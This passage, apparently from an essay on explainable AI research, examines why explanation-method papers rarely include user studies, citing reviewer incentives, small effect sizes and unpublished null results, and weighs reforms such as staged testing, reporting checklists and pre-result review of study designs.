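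Some researchers blame reviewers. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) argues that publishing culture discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain nothing new. The finding that 77% of accepted papers propose a method is consistent with this argument, but it doesn't show that reviewers are responsible, because researchers may submit few papers of any other kind. To find out, someone would have to compare the acceptance rates of method papers and user studies of similar quality.

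The shortage may begin before papers reach review. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a 2023 NeurIPS workshop that he and several colleagues organised to give more attention to practical applications of explanations. They asked for papers on applications but were surprised by how few they received. Rejections can't explain the low number of submissions. The prospect of rejection could still have contributed, because researchers choose their projects long before a workshop asks for papers, and may do so with the main conference's reviewers in mind. This evidence is only indirect, since a paper on applications need not include a user study.

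Lack of awareness is a less convincing explanation. Miller and colleagues criticised the field in 2017 for failing to test explanations with people, after finding no such tests in 23 workshop papers. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed, 11 cited this criticism. Only six of those 11 had a human evaluation, about the same rate as in the other papers, although 11 is a very small sample.

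User studies may also seem less worthwhile because their results apply to one setting. Anyone can compute a deletion score for a new heatmap method and compare it with published scores, but results from a trial with fraud analysts reveal little about radiologists and may not even apply to another team of analysts. It is well established that effects vary widely between experiments, but the idea that this deters researchers from running user studies is only conjecture.

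Finally, researchers have reason to expect disappointing results. The meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues put the average incremental effect of an explanation at $g$ = 0.07. Suppose an author tests an explanation with exactly that effect and has $n$ people in each of two arms. The expected effect, measured in standard errors, is

$$z=\frac{g}{\sqrt{2/n}}$$

With 100 people per arm, $z$ is about 0.5, and the study has only a 7% chance of finding a significant improvement. Some explanations work much better than average, so an author's chances may be higher, but a user study is still a risky way to support a new method. AIhub's *Are Model Explanations Useful in Practice?* (2023), written by researchers who have run such studies in realistic settings, reports null results and describes how difficult the work is.

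No study has measured how often researchers abandon or hide a user study because of its result. Haag found that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains. This could be because null results go unpublished, but weaker study designs could produce the same pattern by themselves. If null results do go unpublished, researchers run more user studies than the counts include, and explanations are less useful than they appear in published work.

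### In defence of fewer user studies

Not every paper needs a trial. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted computed scores for methods that are not yet mature, and Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments for such scores. Testing an early design on users can lead researchers to drop a creative idea or promote a poor one. Small changes to a method's settings can also generate thousands of different explanations, far more than people could evaluate. Studies with underpaid crowdworkers also raise ethical problems.

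These are good reasons to start with computed tests, but they don't justify stopping there. LIME is now ten years old, and in the practitioner survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% of respondents used feature attribution, more than used any other type of explanation. It is unreasonable to call such widely used methods too immature for users.

Another objection is that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations. Like Petsiuk and colleagues' argument for keeping people out of the evaluation, this objection applies mainly to studies that ask for ratings.

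Moshkovitz and colleagues also question whether explainability researchers should keep trying out methods and let the theory catch up, as happened in deep learning. They argue that deep learning always had a clear measure of progress, because researchers could see that a new network made more accurate predictions even if they couldn't explain why. In explainability, a better faithfulness score doesn't reliably mean that anyone is better off, so researchers could spend years on unhelpful methods without noticing.

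This reply seems right for methods meant to help people make decisions. It works less well for research on the internal workings of models, which may aim to understand the model rather than to help a particular user. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt this research from their main criticism, and Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for using explanations to discover scientific principles. Other scientists can check such discoveries directly.

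Papers that aim only at scientific understanding are too few to explain the shortage of user studies at machine learning conferences. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, accounts for about 19% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed. Even if all of these papers aimed only at scientific understanding and none had a user study, leaving them out would raise the share with user studies from 11% to about 13%. Also leaving out every paper on concepts and sparse autoencoders would raise it to at most 21%.

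In the same analysis, 76% of papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance. Since only 11% claimed to have run a user study, at least 65% claimed a concrete benefit without claiming a user study. Some of these benefits don't require one. A researcher can show that a method improves a model's accuracy without recruiting anyone, but has to test the method with engineers to show that it helps them find more bugs.

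### Proposed changes

Suh and colleagues want reviewers to object when a paper claims explainability with little or no evidence. They compare an untested explanation to a drug sold without clinical trials. They also reject the excuse that researchers can skip testing with people because participants are biased or unrepresentative, since the datasets that AI researchers use to measure accuracy have the same problems.

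The comparison with drugs supports testing in stages more than it supports a user study in every paper. Drug companies test most substances in the laboratory and give only the promising ones to patients. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends a series of studies, as in medicine. Explanations could first be put through a randomisation check, then tested with simulated users, lay people and finally experts.

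The researchers in the AIhub article took roughly this approach when they tried to help senior reviewers match conference papers to suitable reviewers, starting with a simplified task and substitute participants. Highlighting similar passages in the submitted paper and the candidate reviewer's profile worked better than explaining the matching model or showing no highlights. They now plan to test this in more realistic conditions. The article calls for more efficient evaluation along these lines, though the earlier stages save money only if they don't rule out explanations that would have helped real users.

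*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) recommends standard reporting guidelines and shared study materials, including tasks, procedures and prototype interfaces. The guidelines would take little effort to adopt and should at least ensure that studies report how many people took part. Shared materials would make it easier to repeat a study with different participants, which is the only way to find out how widely its result applies.

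Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers on explainability:

- **Definition:** the paper states precisely what its explanation is meant to achieve, and for whom.
- **Falsifiable claims:** an experiment could prove the main claim wrong.
- **Faithfulness:** the paper tests whether the explanation reflects the model, instead of just showing a convincing picture.
- **Application:** it describes a concrete use, not a vague benefit such as "helps trust".
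- **Evaluation in context:** it tests the explanation with users in the intended setting or, if that isn't possible, with a computed measure that someone has validated for the task.

Srinivas adds that missing some of these points doesn't make a paper bad, and admits that the co-authors' own papers don't necessarily meet them all. He makes an exception for falsifiability, and thinks authors should consider removing claims that nobody could easily test. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets authors keep skipping the last item, which is by far the most expensive. Nauta and colleagues' figures suggest that this could happen, since quantitative evaluation became slightly more common between 2016 and 2020 but user studies did not.

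Vague advice is another risk. In her blog post, Hullman complains that dozens of position papers have tried to say what explainable AI is missing, often too vaguely for authors to know when they have fixed the problem. The checklist is more specific than most, but it doesn't say how large a user study should be or which arms it needs. A strict demand for user studies could produce many more trials with three colleagues as participants and no baseline. The share of papers with a user study would rise, but researchers would learn very little about which explanations work.

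Fewer but larger studies that compare several existing methods on one real task would be better, but conferences would have to accept papers without a new method. Pičulin and colleagues ask the AI community to value high-quality user studies more, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat evaluation design as a contribution in its own right. Researchers could then specialise in testing, and those who develop new methods would not have to recruit experts such as radiologists themselves.

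Neither proposal fully removes the incentive to avoid null results, because reviewers may still find a positive result more interesting. Conferences could address this by judging a study's design before the results are known, and promising to publish the study even if the explanation turns out not to help. Authors would have to wait for a decision before recruiting participants, so this would suit large trials better than small ones. It would also be hard to fit into a conference's yearly schedule.
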